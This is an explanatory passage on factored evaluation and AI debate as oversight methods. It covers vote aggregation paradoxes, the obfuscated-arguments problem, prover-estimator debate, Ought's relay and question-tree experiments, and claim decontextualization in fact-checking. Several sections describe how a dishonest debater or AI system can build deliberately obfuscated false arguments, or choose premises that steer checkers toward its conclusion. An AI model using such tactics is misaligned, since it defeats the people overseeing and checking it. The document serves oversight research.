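If two checkers each give their claim a 70% chance of being true, the chance that both are true can be anything from 40% to 70%. The lower limit is 40% because each claim has a 30% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 60%. Multiplying the two verdicts gives 49%, which is right if the claims are independent.

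The range widens as the number of claims grows. If exactly one of four drugs caused the rash and each is equally likely to be the cause, then "this drug didn't cause it" is 75% likely for each drug. All four claims can't be true together, yet a rule that accepts any argument whose claims are each more than 50% likely would accept this one. The checkers made no mistake, and none would change their figure after reading the whole file.

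Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates where the honest debater knew that an argument was wrong but not which part. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that claims A and B together refute the honest answer. The honest debater has good independent reasons to trust that answer, so they know A and B can't both be true. If they give each claim a 50% chance of being true, a judge who multiplies the two probabilities will think the argument has a 25% chance of being sound, though the honest debater thinks it has none.

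The remedy is to condition later answers on earlier ones, meaning to answer each question on the assumption that the earlier answers were right. When one debater poses a series of questions, both debaters' answers assume that the questioner's own earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then give A 50% and give B, assuming A, 0%. The probabilities now combine correctly, because

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A).$$

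In the hospital, the second checker would assume that X didn't cause the rash. The right answer then depends on how the claims are related.

| How the claims are related | Second claim, assuming the first | Both claims |
|---|---|---|
| At most one of X and Y caused the rash | 57% | 40% |
| The claims are independent | 70% | 49% |
| One disease would damage both organs | 100% | 70% |

Conditioning requires little extra context when an argument has two to four claims, because the second checker needs the first claim but not the evidence for it. But the twentieth checker would need nineteen earlier claims. A checker must also understand why the earlier claim matters. A checker told to assume that X is innocent, but who doesn't know that the rash has a single cause, will probably still answer 70%.

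### Majorities that contradict each other

Even plain yes-or-no verdicts can combine badly. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court of three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
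|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge on a court is consistent, but a majority accepts each of two premises and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant wins if the court counts votes on liability, but loses if it counts votes on each premise and derives the verdict from the results.

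The gap between the votes on the premises and the vote on the conclusion can be even wider. In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so every premise passes by two votes to one, though all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

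List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can always give a group complete and consistent judgements while working for every combination of consistent individual views, giving everyone equal weight and treating every claim alike. A group can require large majorities, but with $k$ claims it needs more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes to guarantee consistency. That is over 95% for 20 claims, so many claims would remain undecided. The group can also let one person decide everything, but factored evaluation exists because no one person can read everything.

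Factored evaluation usually has people vote on the premises, then derives the conclusion from the results. This guarantees a consistent result, but most of the voters might reject it.

In the court, anyone who reads the ballots can see the conflict. Suppose instead that one judge rules only on the contract and a different judge rules only on the breach. There are six ways to assign the judges, and the defendant is liable in three of them, so the verdict depends on which judge gets which question.

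Larger panels make the verdict more predictable without removing the conflict. Suppose a large pool of checkers divides evenly among the three judges' patterns of opinion, and a separate panel drawn from it votes on each premise. About two thirds of each panel will say yes, so the panels will almost always find the defendant liable, though only a third of the pool would reach that conclusion after considering both premises. The record won't show this conflict, because nobody was asked both questions. The people running the scheme could detect it by giving a sample of checkers the whole argument, if it is short enough.

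Majority votes on separate premises can support a conclusion that most of the voters would reject, and that conclusion is sometimes the better verdict. List's *Group knowledge and group rationality* considers people who are each right about any single premise 54% of the time, independently of one another. When both premises are true, each person judges both correctly only $0.54^2 \approx 29\%$ of the time. A majority vote on the conclusion will therefore usually reject a true conclusion, while majority votes on the premises become more reliable as the group grows.

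He also finds that a group can gain by giving each premise its own specialists, even though each panel is smaller. With 50 people and two premises, each specialist needs to be right about 64% of the time to match the whole group when its members are each right 60% of the time. With 52 people and four premises, each specialist needs to be right about 69% of the time. Concentrating on one question could plausibly improve people's judgement by that much.

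These results support dividing the work when checkers make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. Checkers who all miss the same sentence of a dosing guide meet neither condition. The results also apply only if each premise has a right answer. If checkers disagree about what counts as safe enough, a majority vote reflects the most common standard, and different panels may apply different standards.

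List adds that the outcome can depend on which claims the group treats as premises. For example, if the court votes on whether the contract is valid and whether there is liability, it finds a valid contract and no liability, so it has to conclude that there was no breach. In a claim tree, the author of the argument chooses the premises. An AI system that can predict how checkers will vote could choose premises that lead to the conclusion it is arguing for.

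### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the obfuscated arguments problem, the fault lies within one or a few steps, though it is easily mistaken for a fault between claims because every claim that anyone checks tends to look fine. A checker who received a faulty step might well reject it. But neither debater knows which steps are faulty, so giving each checker more context doesn't show anyone where to look.

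Barnes and colleagues describe an early case in which Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet an argument from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

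Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how to construct such arguments on purpose. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater picks an unrelated statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". In logic, an "if–then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and identifying it requires finding out whether $A$ is true.

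The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with new coin-toss statements $B$ and $C$. This gives four claims, written with ⇒ for "if–then", and exactly one of them is false.

| Facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

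After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 leaf claims, and a debate that follows one path at random has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the false one. Conditioning lets the honest debater say that the claims can't all be true, but the judge has to trust the debater on this.

Checking all 1,024 leaves would expose the error, so the problem affects debate, which examines one path, much more than a scheme like Ought's, which checked every step. But the arguments debate is meant for are too large to check in full. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, since a question may split into subquestions that the model can't answer. Barnes explained in reply to a reader that one can't always tell such a split from a good one without unpacking the entire tree.

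Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a judge can't simply distrust long ones. One honest argument about a physics problem had reached about 30 claims with less than half the tree written out. To favour the honest side at the leaves, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, one debater insists that there must be an error somewhere and the other says that an error is unlikely.

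The honest debater might convince the judge that an argument is suspicious because neither side could be expected to find a flaw in it. That could work for the argument about prime factors, since factoring large numbers is known to be hard. In physics, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, and that kind of suspicion is hard to justify step by step to a layperson. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments, so the problem may be less severe than they feared.

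### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) is the main later attempt to deal with obfuscation. The prover, Alice, answers a question and divides her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely the subclaims are, including how they depend on each other, and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.

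In the next round, Alice divides that subclaim further and Bob estimates the new parts. If his new estimates are inconsistent with his old one, and Alice correctly predicted the direction of the error, she gains points in proportion to its size. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in an error gains more than she has lost.

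In the formal-logic example, Bob can say that each of the four claims has a 75% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. Alice doesn't know which is false either, so she can't predict the direction of his error and gains almost nothing. Under simpler rules, she would have won whenever Bob challenged a true claim. An argument no longer wins by default when neither side can find fault with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can withhold approval until the programmer supplies enough tests.

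Bob can provably hold his own on average against a dishonest Alice without using vastly more computing power than she does, provided each argument has few subclaims. The computation he needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

This protection also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can cast doubt on sound arguments too. She can be sure of winning only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, however the errors are related.

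For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. An argument that needs all of its 20 subclaims is much more fragile. If one subclaim, chosen at random, is wrong, each has a 5% chance of being the wrong one but the conclusion always fails, so $\rho = 20$. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$ for a tree of depth $d$. At depth three, $\rho^d$ is 64 for the first argument and 8,000 for the second.

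The honest physics arguments from 2020 look more like the second case, since an error in any of many claims could invalidate them. Prover-estimator debate would probably reject them unless Alice found a more stable argument for the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a sound but unstable argument from a false one. For mathematical proofs, which are unstable by nature, they suggest checking the proof by computer and using debate for less precise claims.

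An early version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version instead limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. In September 2026, Holland and colleagues still described the guarantee as depending on stability assumptions.

The proof also assumes the human verdict in the last round is correct, so if context loss makes that verdict wrong, the protocol rewards Bob for predicting the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list finding protocols that can cope with systematic human errors as an open problem.

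## Splitting whole problems: the relay and question-tree experiments

In debate, AI systems divide up the argument, but in Ought's early experiments people had to do this difficult work themselves, each with only a few minutes or a few hundred characters. Many attempts failed, and researchers still disagree about whether this is evidence against factored cognition as a whole or only against one way of organising it.

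### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for a relay. Each spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then handed over to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. The first player received only the problem, while later players also received a shared document of notes and whatever code existed so far. Ben Goldhaber led the project with help from Ought's team. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, one of the three researchers who proposed iterated amplification.

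The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are 190,569,291, far too many to list by hand, but a short program can count them. The website checks answers automatically, so a chain ended as soon as someone found the right number.

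Players in the relay could read everything their predecessors had written if they had time, so the context they could take in was limited by minutes. Ought's later film-review experiment limited context by number of characters instead.

The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and they expected the relay to be much slower. Players started 40 problems, but only 25 of the chains grew to more than five people. They solved four problems in a total of 48 hours of work.

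These totals don't show how much slower the relay was. Forty-eight hours is 288 turns, or about seven turns per problem, so the average problem received 72 minutes of work. Many chains stopped before a slow method had a fair chance to succeed. Even so, someone who needed the full 90 minutes for every problem would have solved 32 in 48 hours. The organisers did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

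Some chains did much better than others.

| Problem | Length of chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 attempts | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 people | Unsolved, but with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 people | Unsolved, probably because of one faulty line |

The last of these problems is about numbers like 45656, in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The task is to count those that have up to 40 digits and contain every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program kept a checklist of the digits that had appeared so far, but one line marked the first digit as absent instead of present. A program with this error would miss 9876543210, for instance, because the 9 never appears again. The error was still there when the 41st player finished, by which time the players had spent nearly seven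 hours in total, more than four times the longest estimate for one person.

Someone who saw only the faulty line could not have known it was wrong without knowing what the checklist is for. With one sentence of explanation, many programmers would probably have spotted the mistake within a minute. But no player had the job of checking that line. Each had ten minutes to understand the problem, read a long program and decide where to look. Factored evaluation would instead give each line to a checker, with a note of what the line should do. The 41-person chain is therefore weak evidence about whether people can check small pieces of a program, though it does show how long a small error can survive when nobody is responsible for finding it.

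### Which handovers worked

One player later recalled that taking over a problem sometimes meant getting ten pages of notes on everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, just reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, and the player passed everything on without adding anything.

The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step. In one problem, the group needed code that could quickly test whether a number is prime. The player could write it in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Such a task is also easy to check in isolation, because whether 7,919 is prime doesn't depend on what the program is for. However, the player didn't think every problem could be divided like this. Finding a bug, for example, often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

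Players gradually developed ways to save each other time. They used square brackets and crossed-out text to show which notes a newcomer could skip. In one messy document, they spent several turns tidying up and writing out the next steps. A reader of the results suggested that one in every few players should only organise the notes, and a player recalled that people in at least one document had thought of this themselves.

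More explanation doesn't always help, though. The organisers compared the relay with an experiment in which people passed on advice about using a tool. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. A persuasive but mistaken explanation passed on with a claim may mislead a checker in a similar way.

Goldhaber concluded that software should let players hide whatever the next person doesn't need, and that a plan for dividing a problem should start with what each piece of work has to return. The second lesson is much easier to apply to checking than to programming, because a checker only has to return a verdict. But a bare verdict loses information too. If checker B in the hospital case accepts the dose limit but wonders about the patient's kidneys, nobody else will learn of that doubt from a "yes".

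### Judging music reviews through a tree of questions

In 2019, after moving to factored evaluation, Ought ran a game in which people judged answers rather than producing solutions as they had in the relay. The main question was what a reviewer for the music magazine *Pitchfork* thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for a whole review. Two experts had read the full review, and each proposed an answer. One was honest, while the other was malicious and tried to win with a wrong answer that sounded plausible.

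The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge chose between their answers under the same rules, so that judge could ask further questions too. A branch of the tree ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything. The experts could lie about what the critic meant, but not about the wording of a quotation or its position in the review, so a judge could rely only on those two facts.

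In an invented example, the experts disagree about whether the critic recommends the album, and the judge asks which sentence best sums up the critic's opinion. One expert quotes praise for the drumming, the other quotes a complaint about the album's length, and both quotes are accurate. The new judge has to decide which is more representative, and may ask where each one appears or what the critic writes next.

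The trees quickly became very large. If every judge asks all six questions, the first layer has six subquestions, the second has 36 and the third has 216. In one real tree, which Ought calls an extreme example, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months. They asked 42 subquestions and never answered the main question. Two full layers would also contain 42 subquestions, though the real tree may have had a different shape.

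A later version of the game, called Most Interesting Branch, had the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. In a tree with four full layers, this would reduce the number of subquestions from 1,554 to four. It also made the game much more like debate and gave it the same weakness. An honest expert who can't tell which part of the other's case is false doesn't know which path to choose.

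Judges also made ordinary mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each judge chooses the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake in 42 decisions is then

$$1 - 0.95^{42} \approx 88\%.$$

If three people judge each question and the majority decides, the chance falls to about 26%. Not every mistake would change the final answer, but the risk helps explain why several people judged each step in the later film-review experiment.

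Ought had hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts if they played often enough. Many of their methods relied on particular rules of the game or on features of music reviews, so they were unlikely to work elsewhere. Ought's own employees found it hard to devise better ones. The more promising attempts included these:

- Judges split each answer into separate claims and ask the experts for evidence for each one.
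- Judges ask the experts how likely each answer is to be better, and which parts of it are likely to mislead.
- Judges ask the experts what procedure to use for comparing the answers, and then follow it.
- Each expert sets out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, and judges check the two arguments.

If the judge asks the two experts for a procedure, one of them will recommend a bad one, so the judge must also choose between their procedures. With the last method, judges don't have to think of the right questions. Ought's film-review experiment used a similar design. Ought thought none of these methods was enough by itself.

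In 2019 it concluded that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for this kind of reading task. It did not report how often judges chose the honest answer. A tree that is never finished can't be right or wrong, so the game is better evidence of how much work recursive checking takes than of how accurate it is.

### What the relay results prove

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay had failed just as anyone with experience of ordinary companies would expect. He presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view. In his experience, companies divide intellectual work badly even though most of their employees honestly try to help. Clear boundaries between people's tasks are scarce, and so are people who can coordinate others.

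A relay participant had told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work. In this account, one person, usually the same one, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Turns lasted ten minutes, though Wentworth tentatively remembered five. The participant's story matches only some of the published results, although Wentworth thought it basically matched them. In the Prize Strings chain, players quickly built on each other's work, and in the Empty Chairs chain, they improved the solution step by step.

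Wentworth also remembered predicting in summer 2019 that an upcoming Ought experiment would fail. The relay had ended in November 2018, so he presumably meant a different experiment.

One of Wentworth's business examples is more relevant to checking. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract than the two of them could produce together. An owner reading the lawyer's draft is in much the same position as the doctor who has to approve the dosing argument.

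Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that human organisations are a poor guide to what AI systems could do. Employees often don't share their organisation's goals, and large organisations face outside rules that smaller groups can ignore. The parts of an AI system could also all be copies of one model, so its developers would only have to work out once, in detail, how the parts should cooperate, whereas a company has to train every employee. Shah's impression was that the relay players could also have done significantly better if they had agreed on a method in advance.

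He also pointed out that if each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation with $2^{100}$ members, or about $10^{30}$. He expected that something so large could use strategies impossible for any human organisation, even if the approximation was poor.

Shah had expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone played, he wrote that solving one hard problem about cubes in ten-minute turns seemed almost impossible. He predicted that a relay would be more than 50 times slower than a person working alone and would need over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, but even there he thought the fifth player might ignore the earlier notes, work out the answer and explain it to later players. The participant told Wentworth something similar.

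Shah was fairly optimistic about factored cognition and Wentworth thought it was hopeless, but both considered the poor result predictable. The result can therefore do little to settle their disagreement.

Wentworth accepted Shah's point about working out a method in advance. But he replied that if so much depends on this step, it should be central to the proposals, and researchers should be testing it with people now. He rejected the argument from scale because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also doubted that conflicting goals were the main problem. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

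Wei Dai objected that in standard economic models most of this waste comes from people's different interests. Wentworth thought that even people who agreed on the goal would find it hard to tell which contributions had helped and which had done harm. The 41-person chain fits Wentworth's view quite well, because everyone in it wanted the right answer and nobody found the line that was spoiling it.

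Shah's arguments are less reassuring for human checkers than for AI systems. People aren't copies of one another, and adding more checkers can't recover a sentence that none of them has seen. But people can learn a method in advance.

Wentworth also worried that in a very large tree, persuasive messages would be passed up whether or not they were true. Someone far down might ignore their question and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and anyone persuaded by the message would pass it on. This is mainly a problem for factored generation, in which people pass text up the tree, because checkers can pass up only verdicts.

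Goldhaber drew the weakest conclusion about the relay, saying it hadn't been particularly informative about factored cognition. The groups had found the problems hard, and nobody could tell whether to blame the choice of problems, the mix of players or the software. His reading seems the fairest, given that the relay produced four solutions to 40 problems. If the task had proved easy, the organisers might have held competitions between teams.

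### Finding the next step and checking it

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, thinks that finding the right subquestions may be most of the work in solving a hard problem. A person thinking alone constantly switches between asking and answering, and each answer helps them ask a better question. In Harth's simple model, every answer adds a fixed fraction $c$ of the progress made so far, so after $t$ questions, progress has grown by a factor of

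$$(1+c)^t.$$

If $c$ is 0.1, 20 answers multiply someone's progress by about 6.7. A person working alone might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, because they have to find the answer themselves in a few seconds. They would need about 19,000 questions to make the same progress, but they can ask millions over a lifetime. Someone who has only an hour must stop after a few questions, even if helpers answer every one perfectly.

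Helpers could also suggest the next question, but they would need to understand what the person had already learned, and someone would have to write that down for them. The relay players had the same difficulty, since they could learn what their predecessors had understood about the problem only from the notes.

A checker can avoid this difficulty if someone else has already found the steps. Harth takes an exercise from a linear algebra textbook and divides its proof into seven claims. One of them is

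$$\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1 = \left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this by multiplying out the right-hand side, without knowing what $\lambda$ stands for in the proof or what the exercise is about. Only two of the seven claims require an explanation of the field's specialised concepts. Finding the proof without knowing those concepts would be far harder.

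Harth's predictions reflect the fact that in debate, the AI systems choose the steps and the judge only has to assess them. He gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show that people new to a subject, with at most 30 minutes each, could solve something like the hardest exercise in a textbook by dividing it up. He gave debate about a 20% chance of failing for fundamental reasons, partly because he thought practical problems might stop it first.

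By this reasoning, the relay is mostly evidence about factored generation. The question-tree game is harder to classify, because its judges had to choose between finished answers and also think up the questions that would help them choose. Its unfinished trees are therefore stronger evidence against schemes in which checkers divide the problem themselves than against schemes like Ought's film-review experiment, where checkers received finished claim trees.

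### When the person who knows has left the room

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised another objection, which applies to checking as much as to finding solutions. He was replying to an essay in which Harth argued that a good way of dividing a problem hides its complexity. For example, an hour's study of a chess move might produce only the conclusion that the move is terrible, which a player can use without repeating the analysis.

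Byrnes worries that people often realize they know something relevant only after somebody else speaks. He imagines a person who sits quietly in a team meeting until a colleague suggests an idea. The person tried that idea last week without success, and immediately says so. In factored cognition, he says, it is as if everyone presents a report and then leaves, so nobody who knows about the failed attempt is there to mention it.

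He thinks a single mind works much like the meeting. A programmer can safely rely on the rough rule that Python code runs the same way on Windows and Mac computers, because the programmer also remembers many exceptions. When the code has to find a file, the programmer recalls that the two systems write file locations differently. Someone who has learned only the rule will apply it in the wrong places.

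Suppose a nurse in the hospital has seen the blood test that shows the patient's kidneys are failing. She would object at once if she heard the proposed dose, but her only assigned question is what the patient weighs, so she answers "40 kilograms." Checker B sees the dose limit but doesn't know about the blood test. Neither has made a mistake or has a reason to contact the other.

Debate partly answers this objection because the opposing debater follows the whole argument and has a reason to speak up. In Ought's game, the honest expert had read the entire review and could likewise speak up when a judge asked a question. But if nobody has entered the blood test in the file, the nurse may be the only one who can object. Byrnes described himself as only cautiously pessimistic about factored cognition, and Harth, who had reached similar conclusions, replied that the problem might still have a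 solution. The hospital could show the nurse the whole argument before the doctor approves the dose, but she would have to read everything the scheme was meant to spare her.

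## Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

Checkers who can't read a whole argument may still judge it well if someone writes the context they need into each claim. Researchers who build automated fact-checking systems have a lot of experience with this, because they also split long texts into short claims and judge each one separately. They have found that adding context prevents some errors and causes others.

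### From a long text to a list of verdicts

A language model's answer to a question often mixes true and false statements. A typical fact-checking system deals with such an answer in four steps:

1. **Extract claims.** A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each meant to state a single fact.
2. **Add context.** The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, which is called decontextualization.
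3. **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches Wikipedia or the web for passages about the claim.
4. **Give a verdict.** Another model, the verifier, decides whether the passages support the claim. The system then combines the verdicts into one for the whole text.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, show how splitting a passage into claims can go wrong. Their example is a passage about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, which ends with the statement that the aircraft's success will depend on several factors, including how it performs in combat. One splitting method produced the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which omits both the aircraft's name and what the factor affects. Another method extracted only verifiable facts and dropped the sentence.

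In Ought's film-review experiment, checkers saw only quotations that the experts had chosen, whereas a fact-checking system searches for evidence itself. In the hospital case, a search for the drug's dose limit might find the sentence about weak kidneys even if the system defending the dose had left it out. But the results depend on the claim's wording, so a vague claim can return evidence about the wrong person or drug.

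### What a rewritten sentence must preserve

*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines the task precisely. A sentence $s'$ is a valid rewrite of a sentence $s$ in a context $c$ if a reader can interpret $s'$ with no context, and if it is then true under the same conditions as $s$ in $c$. Native English speakers applied this definition to about 15,000 Wikipedia sentences, spending an average of four minutes on each. The researchers then counted the kinds of edits in a sample of 200.

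| Edit | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or description | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" | 40.5% |
| Limit what a noun covers | "All fights" becomes "All fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" | 13% |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" | 11.5% |
| Add helpful background | "Charles Darwin" becomes "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" | 10% |
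| Limit what the whole sentence covers | A film won a prize "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" | 7% |
| Remove a linking expression | "For instance, Alaska" becomes "Alaska" | 3.5% |

Between 20% and 31% of the sentences, depending on the part of the dataset, needed no edits. Another 9% to 12% were too hard to rewrite with small changes, often because they belonged to a story. Annotators sometimes disagreed about which sentences were too hard. One gave up on a sentence about the death of Castor, while another thought adding "In Greek mythology" was enough. Pairs of annotators agreed 85% of the time on whether a sentence could be rewritten, but since most sentences could be, much of that agreement would have happened by chance.

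The definition leaves out some things that matter in an argument. Suppose someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and the reply is that "their best result thus far" was reaching the 2018 final. The rewritten reply must name Croatia and the World Cup, but it doesn't have to preserve the implication that Croatia has never won. The phrase "thus far" can also stay, because Choi and colleagues assume that the reader knows when the sentence was written. Under the same assumption, a rewriter could leave checker A's claim about the patient's weight undated, even though the nursing note was three weeks old.

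Removing linking expressions is also a problem. Deleting "for instance" from an encyclopedia article loses little, but "therefore" in an argument marks a relation between claims that somebody needs to check.

Political claims often mislead through what they imply, so for *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, trained annotators split more than 1,000 of them into yes-or-no questions about what each claim stated and what it implied. The annotators knew which background mattered because they had a professional fact-checker's explanation of each claim. Someone preparing an argument for checkers has to work out which background matters before anyone has checked the argument.

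### Saying enough without saying more

Suppose a language model's biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson says that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. A verifier given only the atomic claim "She was a medallist" can't tell who "she" is. "Ann Jansson was a medallist" is better, but if another woman of that name won the medal, the verifier may find a page about the other woman and accept the claim.

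A fuller description would fix this, for instance one that says she is a Swedish footballer, played for Hammarby IF and was born on 6 May 1957. But the verifier then has to check the club and the date too. A page about the championships may confirm the medal without mentioning either, and a strict verifier would then reject the claim. If the date of birth is wrong, the verifier rejects a sentence whose main point may be correct, and the verdict doesn't show which part was wrong.

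Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use this example to argue that a good claim is larger than an atomic one but no larger than necessary. Their "molecular" fact meets two criteria:

- **Decontextuality.** Read alone, the claim means what the original meant in its context. It identifies the right people, events and circumstances.
- **Minimality.** Among the rewritings that achieve this, it is the one that the most documents fully support.

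If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of adequate rewritings and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support rewriting $m$, the best choice is

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|.$$

In a standalone claim, "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is better than her name with her date of birth, because more documents about her will mention her sport than her birthday.

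Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from unnecessary detail by having a language model add context to 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim about a "compilation album" with a given title. They then generated evidence that confirmed the original claim but left out one of the added facts. When the model's instructions discouraged additions, the verifier's verdict changed from supported to unsupported for 3.9% of all claims. With looser instructions, it changed for 13.4%. The researchers judged some of these additions necessary. Excluding those, unnecessary detail changed the verdict for 1.7% and 9.6% of claims, respectively.

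They had designed the evidence to expose the problem, so it would probably be rarer in practice. But even if only 1.7% of claims failed for this reason, independently of one another, an argument of 20 claims would have a 29% chance of containing at least one failure. Under Ought's weakest-link rule, a single failure is enough to reject the argument.

A second experiment tested claims with too little detail. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else, and gave the verifier pages about everyone with that name. A verdict on a true claim counted as correct only if it relied on a page about the right person. The researchers also inspected 25 claims rewritten by each method to see how many had just enough detail.

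| Form of the claim | Average length in words | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Just enough detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% | Not assessed |
| Additions discouraged | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% |
| Additions encouraged more freely | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% |

Every kind of rewriting improved accuracy. Looser instructions did slightly better overall than the molecular method, but more than half of the inspected claims rewritten that way contained too much added material. The verifier still accepted about 61% of unsupported molecular claims, partly because a claim that is false of one person could match any of several namesakes' pages. The verifier was a fairly small model and the rewriter was a 2024 version of GPT-4, so the differences between methods are now more informative than the accuracies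 themselves.

*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) examines the conflict between splitting a text into isolated facts and decontextualizing them, which adds other information back in. It finds that a text's factuality score depends on how the system does both. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, since added detail can also be false. The paper proposes showing the verifier the short claim alongside its context, so that the context explains the claim but the verifier only has to confirm the claim itself.

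### Does the missing context change the verdict?

Both criteria for molecular facts depend on someone deciding what a claim means and how much description is enough. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that such judgements are subjective and can mislead. For example, John Smith might be talking about electric vehicles on a podcast. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete without that context, but a verifier who finds that he opposes regulation of healthcare may reject it, although nothing contradicts the original sentence.

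Other claims look incomplete but can be checked as they are. In one of their examples, "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by stopping the Florida recount in a split decision. The claim doesn't name the court, but it can only mean the United States Supreme Court in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), so a search will find the right evidence.

They therefore propose that missing context matters only if including it would change the verdict. Their test has three stages:

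1. **Identify the missing context.** A language model writes $C_{\max}$, a version of the claim $C$ with as much of the relevant context as possible. If nothing is missing, the test ends.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** The system searches separately for evidence about $C$ and about $C_{\max}$.
3. **Compare the verdicts.** The verifier decides whether each version is supported by its own evidence. If $C$ is, the verifier also checks whether the evidence for $C$ supports $C_{\max}$.

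This resembles the definition of context loss used for human checkers, but it compares two versions of a claim instead of one claim with and without its surroundings. The researchers applied it to claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's chatbot. The table shows the results for Claimify, their own method of extracting claims, when the system searched with Google.

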